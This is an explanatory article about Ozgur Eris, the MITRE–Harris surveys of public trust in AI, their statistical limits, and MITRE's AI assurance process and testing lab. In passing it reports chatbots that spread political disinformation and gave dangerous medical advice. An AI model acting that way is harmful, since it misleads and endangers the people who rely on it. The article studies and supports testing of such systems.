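# Ozgur Eris on AI assurance, transparency and regulation

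## Ozgur Eris, MITRE and the two surveys of American trust in AI

Ozgur Eris is an AI specialist who in 2023 headed the Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy Innovation Center at MITRE, an American not-for-profit research company. That year MITRE and the polling firm The Harris Poll published two surveys of Americans' trust in artificial intelligence. The share of adults who agreed that AI was safe and secure fell from 48% in the November 2022 survey to 39% in the July 2023 survey. Large majorities also wanted companies to spend more on AI assurance, which means finding, assessing and managing an AI system's risks throughout its life so that people have good reason to rely on it. Eris discussed the second survey in an interview with the trade magazine Computerworld, and wrote two papers with MITRE colleagues, one on regulating AI and one on assuring it.

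### MITRE and Eris's work there

MITRE has about 10,000 employees and operates several federally funded research and development centers, which the US government funds and outside organisations run. MITRE's AI work for government sponsors includes building tools that test whether new AI products do what their makers promise.

MITRE has a stake in the subject of its own surveys, because an organisation that does AI assurance gains when the public asks for more of it. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy Innovation Center*, a MITRE web page, lists AI assurance and the testing of AI systems among the services of the center that Eris headed, and in March 2024 MITRE opened a laboratory for this kind of work. Futurism counted MITRE's evident enthusiasm for AI among the biggest caveats to the first poll. MITRE commissioned the surveys and decided which results to put in its press releases, though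 Harris did the polling and MITRE's interest doesn't make the numbers wrong.

The record of Eris's positions covers only a short period. In May 2023 MITRE described Eris as its chief engineer for AI and autonomy. In June, the author notes to MITRE's *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023) listed Eris as managing director of the center, leading more than 200 AI engineers and scientists. Eris had previously been the center's distinguished chief engineer and had set up its department for AI-enhanced discovery and decisions. Eris therefore probably took over the center between the two surveys. The newest publication listed in MITRE's staff profile, *Ozgur Eris, Ph.D*, is a June 2025 response to a federal request for information on the national plan for AI research.

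The May announcement concerned the AI Institute for Societal Decision Making, which Carnegie Mellon University leads with a $20 million grant from the National Science Foundation. The institute builds AI tools to help people make critical decisions in fields such as disaster management and public health. Eris and another MITRE researcher, Paul Lehner, took charge of its research on what leads the public, and the people and organisations that make consequential decisions, to use or avoid AI help. Possible factors include ethics, risk, equity and transparency. Eris said that, as an operator of federal research centers, MITRE could identify suitable national problems, connect the researchers with the agencies responsible and move the results into government use. The announcement also cited the 48% figure from the first survey as a sign that the research mattered.

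That is the closest documented link between Eris and the first survey. MITRE's press releases on the two surveys quote Douglas Robbins, its vice president of engineering and prototyping, and Rob Jekielek, a managing director at Harris, but do not mention Eris.

### What "AI assurance" means

In the June 2023 paper, Eris and four colleagues give MITRE's fuller definition of assurance as a process that provides "justified confidence in an AI system's ability to operate effectively", with a level of risk that is acceptable to the people it affects. "Effectively" here means only that the system meets its functional requirements and produces valid outputs. The risks depend on how the system is used and may concern safety, security, fairness, reliability or privacy, among other things.

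Assuring a program that marks possible cancer cells for a pathologist would mean testing it on slides like those it will be used on, checking whether it misses more cancers in some groups of patients than in others, and finding out whether an outsider could tamper with it. This work would continue after release, since a hospital might buy a new scanner whose images differ from those the developers used.

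The survey statement was much less detailed. In 2022, Harris asked people whether they agreed that industry should invest more in "AI assurance measures to protect the public". Someone who had never heard of assurance could easily agree, because the wording includes the benefit of protecting the public.

### How Harris ran the surveys

Harris surveyed 2,050 US adults online on November 3–7, 2022, and 2,063 on July 13–17, 2023. Both times it used its "omnibus", a regular survey on which clients buy space for their own questions, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Between the two surveys, on November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought generative AI to a mass public.

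Harris also put many of the first survey's questions to a separate group of 200 "tech experts" in October 2022. According to the slides MITRE (2023) published with the results, these were people who work in technology, follow technology news, read trade publications, attend conferences and belong to associations. None of this requires knowledge of AI in particular, so they are better thought of as technology professionals than as AI researchers.

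For most of the statements below, the percentages combine people who agreed "strongly" and "somewhat". The 2022 figures come from the slides, and the 2023 figures come from MITRE's September 19 press release, *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023). A dash marks a figure that is in neither document.

| Statement | Public, Nov. 2022 | Tech experts, Oct. 2022 | Public, July 2023 |
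|---|---|---|---|
| Today's AI is safe and secure | 48% | 66% | 39% |
| AI is ready for mission-critical defense uses | 54% | 73% | 46% |
| AI's main purpose is to assist and empower consumers | 71% | 85% | 64% |
| Industry should invest more in AI assurance | 70% | 92% | 81% |
| AI should be regulated | 82% | 91% | – |
| Industry should share its assurance practices before products reach the market | – | – | 85% |
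| Government, industry and academia should join in a national effort to make AI safe | – | – | 85% |

The experts trusted AI more than the public did and were also more supportive of regulating it, so people can evidently trust today's systems and still want oversight.

The release reports 2023 support for regulation only by generation: 78% of Gen Z, 82% of millennials, 86% of Gen X and 90% of baby boomers. Those figures suggest total support in the low or mid 80s, about the same as in 2022. But support for spending on assurance, which started lower, rose by 11 points. Support for a national effort differed little by party, at 82% of Republicans, 87% of Democrats and 85% of independents.

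Trust also depended heavily on what the AI was for. In 2022, 72% were comfortable with AI that recommends films and series, 49% with AI that helps process federal benefits, and 35% with a driverless taxi. In 2023, 54% were more concerned than excited about AI, but 62% of millennials were more excited than concerned, compared with 30% of boomers. The most common worries were cyberattacks (80%) and identity theft (78%). Among people with jobs, 52% worried that AI would replace them.

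Distrust has not risen on every measure. Harris had asked 2,037 adults about five of the same dangers in October 2021, and concern about all five fell over the following year. Worry about malicious use went from 82% to 78%, worry about a lack of transparency from 79% to 69%, and worry about AI running core infrastructure such as water and electricity from 77% to 63%. These questions differ from the one about safety and security, so the three rounds do not form a single series, but the falls make it hard to read the 2023 result as another step in a steady decline in trust.

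### Errors in the published figures

Some wrong versions of these results still circulate, and two of them began with MITRE. *AI Trends*, a MITRE web page about both surveys, gives the 39% as a finding of November 2022, but further down lists it as the newer figure, "down 9 points from November 2022". The first survey's result was 48%, as MITRE (2023) reported in its release of February 9 and again in *AI Trust Gap*, an earlier web page.

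The September release mistakenly lists millennials twice in its figures on comfort with government agencies using AI to make decisions that directly affect people. It gives 47% for Gen Z, 45% for millennials, 34% for Gen X and 24% for "millennials" again. The last figure is almost certainly for boomers, who come fourth everywhere else the release lists the generations.

Computerworld's *With AI, there's a trust gap based on gender, age*, as reposted by Hi-Network, copies that slip. It also pairs the 39% from July 2023 with a 78% who worry about malicious use, which matches the November 2022 result. It reports that 52% of respondents "believe" AI will replace their jobs, whereas in the release 52% of employed respondents worry that it will.

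Axios' headline, *Most U.S. adults don't believe benefits of AI outweigh the risks* (2023), overstates the finding that 54% were more concerned than excited, because a person can be more concerned than excited about a technology and still think its benefits outweigh its risks. Datanami's *Americans Don't Trust AI and Want It Regulated* (2023) makes a smaller error, giving the sample size as 2,500 instead of 2,050.

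### Is a nine-point fall more than chance?

Two random samples of the same population will give slightly different answers even if nobody has changed their mind. The usual way to judge a change is to compare it with the standard error of the difference, which measures how far apart the two results would typically land by luck alone. With 48% of 2,050 people and 39% of 2,063, it is:

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 2,050 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 2,063) ≈ 0.015

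That is about 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3 points, so the nine-point fall is far outside it. The 11-point rise in support for assurance spending is also far outside its own margin. Weighting the answers usually widens these margins, but it would have to increase the variance about ninefold before chance could plausibly explain the nine-point fall.

All of this assumes random samples, which Harris almost certainly did not have. MITRE does not explain in its notes on method how Harris found its respondents. But in the notes to an older poll, the firm, then called Harris Interactive, said that it chose from people who had already agreed to take its surveys, and that it avoided the phrase "margin of error", which it considered misleading. The pollster Gary Langer made the same point in a talk to the American Association for Public Opinion Research,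 quoting the association's own guidance against reporting a margin of sampling error for volunteer samples (Langer, 2026). The formula is valid only if every adult has a known chance of selection. In a volunteer panel nobody knows those chances, and for some people the chance is zero. OPRE (2024), a US government research office, points out that such panels leave out everyone without internet access, and Gallup advises against using them for topics closely tied to internet access, which may well include attitudes to AI.

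Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In 2021 Pew put the same questions to six online samples of about 5,000 adults each and compared the answers with 28 facts known from government data. The three volunteer samples were off by 5.8 points on average, and the three randomly recruited samples by 2.6. For adults under 30 the volunteer samples were off by about 11 points, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact figures for Gen Z. Pew traced much of the error to "bogus respondents" who make little effort and tend to answer yes to everything. If Harris's sample included such respondents, they would have raised agreement with every statement in the table.

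An error of that kind affects the levels more than the change between them. These data cannot establish whether 39% or 45% of Americans thought AI was safe in July 2023. But if Harris recruited in the same way both times, much of the bias should cancel when one result is subtracted from the other. A change in careless yes-saying cannot explain the whole pattern, because it would push all the answers in the same direction, and belief in AI's safety fell while support for assurance rose. The second panel may have contained more people who were wary of AI, in some way that demographic weighting did not correct. That would produce both changes, and no formula for sampling error would detect it. The fall is probably real, but its size is less certain than the three-point margin of error suggests.

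## What Eris said about AI assurance, and what the survey answers support

Eris commented on the survey in Computerworld's 2023 article about it, mostly describing what AI assurance requires. Hi-Network reposted the full text, and the first two paragraphs of the repost match the excerpt that a news aggregator took from Computerworld's feed. MITRE's web notice about the article, titled *Computerworld*, quotes only Douglas Robbins.

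### The interview, claim by claim

According to Computerworld's paraphrase, Eris said that AI assurance means providing maximum value while protecting society from harm. A year later, MITRE (2024) used nearly the same words in the executive summary of its assurance paper, which Eris's staff profile lists among Eris's publications. It called for a repeatable engineering approach to "extract maximum value from AI while protecting society from harm". This goal gives no way to settle conflicts between value and protection. For example, a fraud detector can catch more false claims by holding up more honest ones, and somebody still has to decide how many late payments are acceptable for each fraud caught.

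Eris then said that an AI system must meet expectations for "technical, data, and scientific integrity" and reliably produce the outcomes people want, but that assurance requires more than this. The system must also permit organisational oversight, be safe and secure, and empower people, which for Eris includes being "interpretable by and answerable to those it empowers". For example, a program that recommends whether a government agency should grant disability benefits could meet the first two conditions and fail the others. Its code may work as designed, its data may be accurate, and its recommendations may usually match those of experienced staff. Officials could still have no way to inspect or overrule it, an outsider might be able to tamper with it, and nobody may be able to see why it turned a claim down.

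"Answerable" is the hardest of these words to apply. A program can't pay compensation or be fired, so in practice some person or organisation must answer for it. On its web page about the surveys, MITRE put responsibility on the people who use AI for cyberattacks or disinformation, and reported that more than 75% of adults worried that AI users might not be held accountable. MITRE's description of who is responsible doesn't cover an agency whose software wrongly refuses a claim. Eris's wording also leaves a gap in this case, because the software empowers the agency's staff but only affects the applicant.

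The remaining conditions partly protect the applicant. In Computerworld's paraphrase, AI should protect individual privacy, address inequities its use might cause, and serve humanity's interests in line with human values, ethics, rights and social norms. Engineers can measure some of this, such as whether a program wrongly refuses one group more often than another, but they can't measure agreement with "human values" in the same way because people disagree about what they are. The conditions can also conflict, since checking for unequal errors often requires personal data that a strict privacy rule would stop the agency from collecting.

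Eris finished by predicting that neglecting these needs would probably do harm, while meeting them would probably make AI more trustworthy and leave people "better positioned to calibrate their trust in useful technologies". The claim about trustworthiness is close to true by definition, because a safe, secure and fair system is what most people mean by a trustworthy one. The claim about calibration is empirical, and it also depends on somebody telling users what the tests found, because a system might meet every condition on Eris's list without its users knowing.

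In the quoted remarks, Eris doesn't call for independent testing, a new law or the publication of test results. A company's own review board might satisfy "organisational oversight". Computerworld's reporter, not Eris, wrote that the poll pointed to a need for more assurance and more government regulation. The omission doesn't show that Eris opposed any of these things, since the article contains only a few sentences from Eris, who had co-written a paper on AI regulation that June.

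Eris had talked about managing users' expectations before, on a February 2022 episode of MITRE's Tech Futures podcast about designing personalities for machines. The host described Microsoft research on voice assistants, which found that the more human-like the intelligence people expected, the more likely they were to end up disappointed. Eris suggested that a machine with some humility could reduce the problem by making clear that it has limitations and isn't human. Eris's colleague Jeff Stanley added that, in some studies, machines that apologised or warned of possible failure could make mistakes and still seem competent. A warning helps if it comes when the machine is likely to fail, but a charming apology after every error could lead people to trust the machine more than they should.

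### What Robbins recommended

Robbins said more about policy. In a statement that Axios quoted, Robbins pointed to chatbots that had spread political disinformation and given dangerous medical advice. Robbins recommended strengthening existing regulation and increasing public and private investment in AI assurance. MITRE's web page repeats this and adds that companies should look for ways to collaborate. In MITRE's slides on the first survey, Robbins had already suggested cybersecurity as a model for that, since companies in that field share information and disclose vulnerabilities even though they compete.

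Much of Robbins's case was about adoption. In remarks that appear in MITRE's *NPR*, Robbins said that if people don't trust AI, they may mostly limit it to less important tasks such as recommending films. In the slides, Robbins warned that distrust would delay, and might prevent, better results for patients and safer roads, and argued that better assurance would make consumers more comfortable with new products. A later MITRE web page, *AI Assurance*, describes addressing the "trust gap" as central to MITRE's assurance work.

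MITRE (2024) was still using the polls this way in June 2024. It cited the 48% who thought AI was safe and the 78% who feared malicious use, and concluded that the United States must strengthen its commitment to assurance. The paper misdates the 48% figure to 2023, and MITRE had published the newer figure of 39% nine months earlier.

### From the answers to the recommendations

Some of Robbins's recommendations go beyond the survey results MITRE published. The 81% agreed that industry should invest more in assurance, but Robbins also asked for public investment, and MITRE depends heavily on public money. The call for a national effort by government, industry and academia, which 85% backed, comes closer but doesn't mention spending. On regulation, Harris asked in 2022 whether AI should be regulated "to ensure adequate consumer protection". People who want agencies to enforce existing law could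 agree with that, as could people who want a new AI law.

People who had never heard of assurance could also agree with the 2022 statement. MITRE printed it without defining assurance in the slides and in *Harris AI Poll*, the web version of the same results. In its September 2023 release, MITRE explained assurance as measures attesting that an application does what people expect of it, without unacceptable risks and in the right context, but it did not say whether respondents saw that explanation. If Harris added the explanation in July, the new wording could account for some of the 11-point rise in support between the surveys.

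The first survey illustrates how easily people endorse a well-described aim. Only 28% of respondents had heard of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five principles published in 2022. Yet when Harris described the principles, such as protection from unsafe systems and from discrimination by algorithms, between 88% and 92% called each one important. Those answers are probably sincere, but respondents could support the aims as Harris described them without any view on how to achieve them or what to give up for them. The statement on assurance has the same weakness, because Harris did not mention that more testing may mean higher prices or later releases.

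The fact that people want assurance also doesn't show that it would raise their trust. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reported a 2025 Gallup poll in which 30% of those who favoured keeping safety rules trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 56% of those who preferred the fastest possible development. The most likely explanation is that distrust leads people to want rules. To test whether rules would then reduce that distrust, researchers could tell a random half of respondents that an independent laboratory has tested a product, give the other half the same description without that fact, and compare the two groups' willingness to use it. MITRE reported no such comparison from either survey.

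Robbins also proposed education, arguing that people more familiar with AI, such as the technology professionals in the first survey, were more likely to trust it. Later evidence is mixed. In the 2025 Gallup poll, 46% of AI users trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 31% of all adults. But people who already trust AI are more likely to start using it, so that gap doesn't show that familiarity creates trust. According to Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), the share of adults who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 60% in 2025 to 68% in June 2026, while trust stayed low and largely unchanged. In a separate series with Bentley University, Gallup found that attitudes to AI became less positive in 2026 after improving for two years.

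### Calibrated trust as a reply

Eris has a good reply to much of this. In the interview, Eris's stated aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable a system is, so the argument doesn't fail if assurance might not make people trust AI more. *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams*, a University of Michigan project page, describes how people who trust a machine too much leave it unsupervised for too long, while people who trust it too little watch it so much that their other work suffers.

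Suppose that a program answers 90% of routine queries correctly. Each right answer saves a clerk 5 minutes and each wrong one costs 60 minutes to put right. Using it unchecked then changes the clerk's time per query by:

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 60 = −1.5 minutes

The clerk loses time on average. A clerk who believed the program was right 99% of the time would expect to gain more than 4 minutes and would mistakenly rely on it. Publishing the true figure would lower that clerk's trust and improve the decision. If an error took only 20 minutes to fix, the same program would save 2.5 minutes per query, and a clerk who thought it was right only 60% of the time would be wrong to reject it. Engineers who work on calibration accept that a system must sometimes tell its user to trust it less, and a presentation to NDIA, the American defence industry association, includes this advice.

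This reply protects Eris's position but removes most of the support the survey could give it. Judging calibration requires measuring both how much people trust a system and how reliable it is. Harris measured only attitudes, and didn't ask about a particular system. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses a standard definition of trust as an attitude about whether something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The statement "Today's AI technologies are safe and secure" covers both film recommendations and driverless taxis, so no single level of agreement with it would be right.

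The fall from 48% to 39% might have been an improvement. If people became warier because they had seen chatbots give dangerous medical advice, as Robbins suggested, some of them may have been correcting an earlier mistake. An organisation that wants calibrated trust has no reason to regret that, but one that wants to close a trust gap does. Publishing a system's test results serves both aims when the results are good, but the aims conflict when the results are bad. MITRE doesn't aim only for more trust, since on its web page about the surveys it also mentions helping people make informed decisions about the costs and benefits of adopting AI.

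### Where opinion stood in 2025 and 2026

Newer polls ask more directly about regulation and independent testing, and several offer respondents a choice. Their sponsors have different interests. Gallup ran its 2025 poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to lead in AI and so has no obvious reason to welcome support for slower development. The AI Policy Institute argues for stronger regulation, so it benefits from the support for regulation among the 1,007 likely voters polled in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Verasight, a survey company, sponsored its own poll, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), and striking results advertise its services. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) bring their universities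 publicity, but neither university has an evident stake in the answers.

| Poll | Date | Question or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | 2025 | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slows, or develop as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% |
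| Verasight | June 2026 | Support or oppose required independent review of the most powerful systems before release | 89% to 11% |
| Rutgers | August 2026 | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% to 25% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Support or oppose making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% to 9% |

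Support for regulation is broad, and it doesn't depend on MITRE's wording or on one sponsor. News organisations report similar results. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported a Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. The size of the majority depends on the question, though. In the Rutgers poll, which used the word "strictly" and offered an alternative that mentioned innovation, 59% chose regulation, compared with 80% or more in some of the other polls.

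Most respondents may not see slower development as a drawback, although the questions that mention it seem to present it as one. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults held that view in a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, while 8% thought development was too slow. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. However, Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China, and that it is unclear how they would rank this against safety.

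In the 2025 Gallup poll, 72% said independent experts should do the testing, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for each company. Verasight's respondents backed independent review by a larger margin, 89% to 11%, but that question had no option for people who weren't sure. The same poll also asked whether people trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to determine whether a particular model was safe. That question let them say they weren't familiar enough with the situation, and 56% did. Some of the difference is natural because the second question was about a specific dispute, but it suggests that much of the support for independent testing comes from people who agree with the principle but haven't followed the details.

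Even so, the newer polls support mandatory independent testing, which is more definite than Eris's quoted remarks or Robbins's recommendations. On September 29, 2026, President Trump announced an agreement under which AI companies would voluntarily accept third-party safety assessments in place of new federal rules. Three months earlier, voters polled by the AI Policy Institute (2026) had preferred required review to voluntary review by nearly three to one. In Quinnipiac's poll, which finished two days before the announcement, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

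## How MITRE proposes to assure and test an AI system

In June 2024 MITRE published a procedure for assuring individual AI systems, from the first idea through the years after release. Eris wrote the paper with Douglas Robbins, Ariel Kapusta, Lashon Booker and Paul Ward, all of MITRE. They argue that assuring AI in general is not very useful and may not be feasible, because the risks depend on what people use a system for. A detail invented by a language model does far more harm in a summary of a patient's drug allergies than in a draft newsletter. The procedure therefore applies to an AI-enabled system, meaning the complete product or service, including its other software, data and users.

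### From "justified confidence" to managing risk

The five authors define AI assurance as a process for "discovering, assessing, and managing risk" throughout a system's life, so that it operates effectively and benefits its stakeholders. The outputs of an effective system must "empower humans to achieve their goals", an aim Eris had also mentioned in the interview.

MITRE's 2023 definition was stricter in one respect, because it required the process to provide "justified confidence" in the system. In comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, MITRE (2023) traced the phrase to an international software standard. Under that standard, the more people depend on a system, the stronger their grounds for confidence must be. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024), dated March 27, adopted the phrase and credited MITRE for it. MITRE had switched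 to its new definition in a press release two days earlier.

The old wording requires that people end up with good reason to rely on the system, while the new wording describes the work and its purpose. Under the new wording, a company could discover, assess and manage risks diligently and still have too little evidence to justify relying on its product. The difference is smaller in practice, because the 2024 paper also requires any remaining risk to be within acceptable limits. The paper acknowledges that some stakeholders may still find the risk too high after seeing the results.

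### The assurance plan and the four steps

The main product of the process is an AI assurance plan, a document that stays with the system for its whole life. MITRE divides it into three parts:

- **Process management** lists the assurance tasks, the time and resources for each, the people who carry them out and approve the results, and the organisation's own policies on AI.
- **System characterization** describes the problem, the system and its expected uses, and contains the requirements and the risk assessment. The requirements must be testable.
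- **Life cycle implementation** consists of six protocols, for sharing assurance information, controlling versions, approving changes, handling reported problems, monitoring the system, and testing it.

Four steps fill in the plan.

| Step | Main work | What it adds to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Discover assurance needs | Break down the task, the AI and its expected effects; look for foreseeable misuse and for needs that conflict | All of process management; the system description and requirements in system characterization |
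| Characterize and prioritize risks | Estimate how severe and how likely each harm is and how much risk people will tolerate; rank the risks | A first risk assessment, in system characterization |
| Evaluate risks | Test the components separately, then the whole system, then the system with users and in working conditions | A fuller risk assessment, based on evidence |
| Manage risks | Reduce, avoid, share or transfer each risk, then evaluate the system again | The six protocols of life cycle implementation; an updated risk assessment |

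Much of this comes from older standards for machinery, medical devices and information security. MITRE puts more weight on risk discovery than those standards do, because engineers understand the hazards of AI less well than those of machines. Ward, Stanley and colleagues published the manual for MITRE's first-step tool, *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance (v1.0)*, in October 2024. MITRE also counts harms too mild for a safety engineer to worry about, if they make the system less useful.

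The third step becomes more rigorous as development advances. A team with an early idea might only show users a paper mock-up, while a team about to release a product would need to measure failure rates. The remedy in the fourth step may be non-technical, such as restricting who sees sensitive data or training the staff who use the system.

A team that followed the steps in order could decide how to test its system after seeing the results, and choose a pass mark the system had already reached. This weakness arises because the authors put the testing protocol in the fourth step, as part of life cycle implementation, but most of the testing happens in the third. The testable requirements from the first step limit the problem, and so does repeating the process, which the authors expect teams to do until the system reaches the desired level of assurance. But each organisation has to set that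 level itself. The authors acknowledge that no standard yet exists for judging how consequential a system is and how much assurance it therefore needs, and they compare the field to cybersecurity two decades ago.

### The hospital robot

MITRE's worked example is a robot that measures hospital patients' vital signs without touching them. MITRE bought a general-purpose robot and installed its own software for navigation and measurement, according to slides released in August (MITRE, 2024). After a clinician gives it a task, the robot finds the patient's room, checks the patient's identity, takes the measurements with a camera, enters them in the medical record and returns to where it started.

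MITRE says the team began with the process-management part of the plan, then wrote the system characterization during development. Some of the needs the team found went beyond ordinary safety. For example, patients and clinicians had to accept the robot, so it had to avoid wasting their time.

The team judged many of the risks unimportant but picked out two hazards. If the robot mistook one patient for another, it could put readings in the wrong medical record, and doctors might then give the wrong treatment. Getting lost would usually just delay care or waste time, but the team expected it to happen often. Early evaluation supported both judgments, and the team changed the design.

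To prevent mistaken identity, it arranged the software so that several unlikely and independent failures would have to occur together. The slides give wristband checks, confirming the patient's name and asking for a date of birth as examples of the methods. Suppose that the robot is facing the wrong patient and that each of three checks misses the error once in 100 times. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is:

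0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That is one in a million. But if one patient in 1,000 is confused enough to confirm any name and date of birth, two of the checks fail together, and the overall chance rises to about 11 in a million. The protection depends heavily on the failures being independent, so the team would have to test the checks together, with the kinds of patients a hospital has.

For the other hazard, the team added a separate positioning system, which the authors liken to indoor GPS, to check the robot's own estimate of where it was.

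The team then repeated the process on the completed robot and found 58 risks. The new components could fail in new ways, and the team had planned for these failures so that they would not cause harm. The team tested the robot's software offline and in simulation, then ran tests on the robot itself and with human participants. It concluded that the risks were adequately controlled, though improving some components could make harmful failures even rarer.

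The count of 58 risks is hard to interpret alone, since a more thorough team would list more risks for the same robot. The paper doesn't give failure rates, the number of trials or what counted as adequate, so a hospital couldn't use the example to decide whether the robot was safe enough for its wards.

The team also designed the measures for after release but did not carry them out. For example, its change-management protocol required staff to review any change and run automatic tests on it, with further evaluation where necessary. No hospital used the protocol, so the example doesn't show whether it would have caught a software update that made the robot worse at recognising wristbands. MITRE itself wrote the robot's software, assessed it and judged the result. Developers normally test their own prototypes, but the example gives no evidence of how the process works when a developer dislikes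 an assessor's findings.

### Trials on other organisations' systems

MITRE also tried the process on a policy search tool, a biometric system, a program that recommends courses of action and a microscope with AI. The microscope is a better test of independence than the robot, because a commercial company made it. It marks possible cancer cells over the image a pathologist sees. MITRE wrote software that changed the focus and lighting of the images and added colour distortion and dark edges, as imperfect lenses do. The microscope then had trouble identifying potentially cancerous cells, and MITRE suggested that the company refine it before clinical use.

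The slides also describe a review of automated checks on passports and driving licences. MITRE warned that such systems might match faces less accurately for some demographic groups and were vulnerable to falsified data. It also warned that staff may misjudge how reliable the checks are, and so trust them too much or hardly use them. This is the problem of calibrated trust that Eris raised in the interview.

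MITRE calls the trials "lightweight, rapid investigations". They gave useful results early, since the report from the first step was sometimes valuable without the other three steps. In one trial, some of the problems arose because the designers had not properly used specialist knowledge of the field, which standard metrics were unlikely to detect. The trials show that the process can find real faults, but not that it finds more than ordinary testing would, because MITRE did not have a second team examine the same systems with ordinary methods.

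### The AI Assurance and Discovery Lab

MITRE ran these trials in its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab, which it opened at its headquarters in McLean, Virginia, on March 25, 2024. Bloomberg (2024) reported that the lab could hold 50 people and serve 4,000 more remotely. The lab's head, the robotics engineer Miles Thompson, told Bloomberg that MITRE staff had often received requests for "one-off" assessments. According to FedScoop's *MITRE launches lab to test federal government AI risks*, Thompson said that MITRE would now provide assurance "as a service" and gave the example of recent work with the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency and its industry partners had asked how a standard for aircraft software might change to cover AI.

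The lab has two rooms where researchers can watch people use AI in simulated tasks, and MITRE has software that measures how those people respond. It also has an isolated environment for testing language models and a searchable collection of metrics, datasets and earlier investigations. Its staff do "red teaming", which means attacking a system as an adversary would in order to find its weaknesses.

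Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, said in the opening announcement that the lab could be a blueprint for "a national network of AI assurance facilities". MITRE hoped to open its own lab to federal agencies first and to private companies "soon" after. In the June paper, Eris and the other authors propose linking MITRE's lab with specialised labs for different sectors. The proposal follows from their view that risks depend on use, since a health lab would have the clinicians and patient data needed to test a microscope. By August 2024 the network had at least one other member, a health lab at UMass that MITRE listed as following its blueprint.

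The labs in such a network would need to use terms in the same way. In *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)*, which MITRE posted online in 2025, Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024) reviewed about 50 frameworks and reports available by mid-2023. They found many shared themes but no common scheme or vocabulary. One influential framework treats safety and security as a single theme, while the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the US government's voluntary guidance, separates safety and pairs security with resilience. Some documents define terms circularly. Two labs could therefore assess the same product against different requirements and both call it assured.

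Ward and colleagues combined the frameworks into 11 categories, such as "safe", "private" and "accountable", containing 66 specific needs. Some needs repeat, so the list has about 50 distinct terms. "Transparent", for example, appears in seven categories with a different emphasis in each. The list is a useful checklist for the discovery step, though MITRE presents it as a first step towards a standard and not as a replacement for an organisation's own framework. It includes "auditable" and "provide oversight and regulation", but not independent testing as a separate need.

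### Who pays, who chooses the tester and who can block a release

Clancy said the lab would provide "independent assessment" of AI systems' security, safety and efficacy. In the same announcement, Cedric Sims, a senior vice president, said it would "complement and validate" clients' own testing. MITRE requires less in the June paper. It defines testers as "internal or third-party organizations", so a company could follow the whole process with only its own staff. A year earlier, MITRE had endorsed a claim by the researcher Jakob Mökander and colleagues that language models require external audits, but it does not repeat the claim in the 2024 paper.

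MITRE has a fair case for its independence, since it has no shareholders, sells no commercial products and does not compete with industry. But its conclusion that no political or commercial pressure influences its findings is too strong. The federal agencies that fund MITRE's research centers also want AI systems to work. An agency has good reason to want an honest test of something it's about to buy, because it will have to deal with any failures, but it may also have a deadline or have already announced the project. If private companies become clients, some of the lab's work may depend on the firms whose products it tests. MITRE doesn't explain in its announcement, paper or slides what clients pay or whether the lab will publish unfavourable results.

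The lab's aims also create some pressure, because MITRE lists increasing AI adoption alongside reducing the risk of deployment. FedScoop reported that Clancy warned at the opening against getting "tangled up in security" at the expense of opportunity. An assessor can want adoption and still fail a bad product, as MITRE's advice about the microscope suggests. But a client that wants strict scrutiny might reasonably prefer a tester with no stated interest in increasing AI adoption.

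In the paper's example of a government purchase, the program office picks the testers, who must then conduct their tests independently. This office is the part of an agency that buys and deploys the system. Having it choose the testers is better than letting the seller choose, but the office is also responsible for creating the assurance plan and getting the system into use. In the paper's other example, a company seeks certification for AI software that flies a drone. The company's developers work with testers to gather the evidence, but the authors don't specify who selects those testers.

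Only regulators clearly have the power to block a release, because they decide whether a regulated system may operate. Testers contribute findings to the plan. If no regulator covers a product, the company decides, and it could release the product against a tester's advice. MITRE, for example, could only make a suggestion to the microscope's maker. An organisation could give a tester the power to block a release without changing the process. The plan must already name the people who approve the results of each assurance task, so the organisation could include an outside tester among them and agree not to release the system without that tester's approval.

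### The 2025 framework and MITRE's case for testing

A later framework, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), includes a formal approval. Kapusta wrote it with five staff of the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and a researcher from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. It defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. This definition restores the idea that MITRE had dropped from its own.

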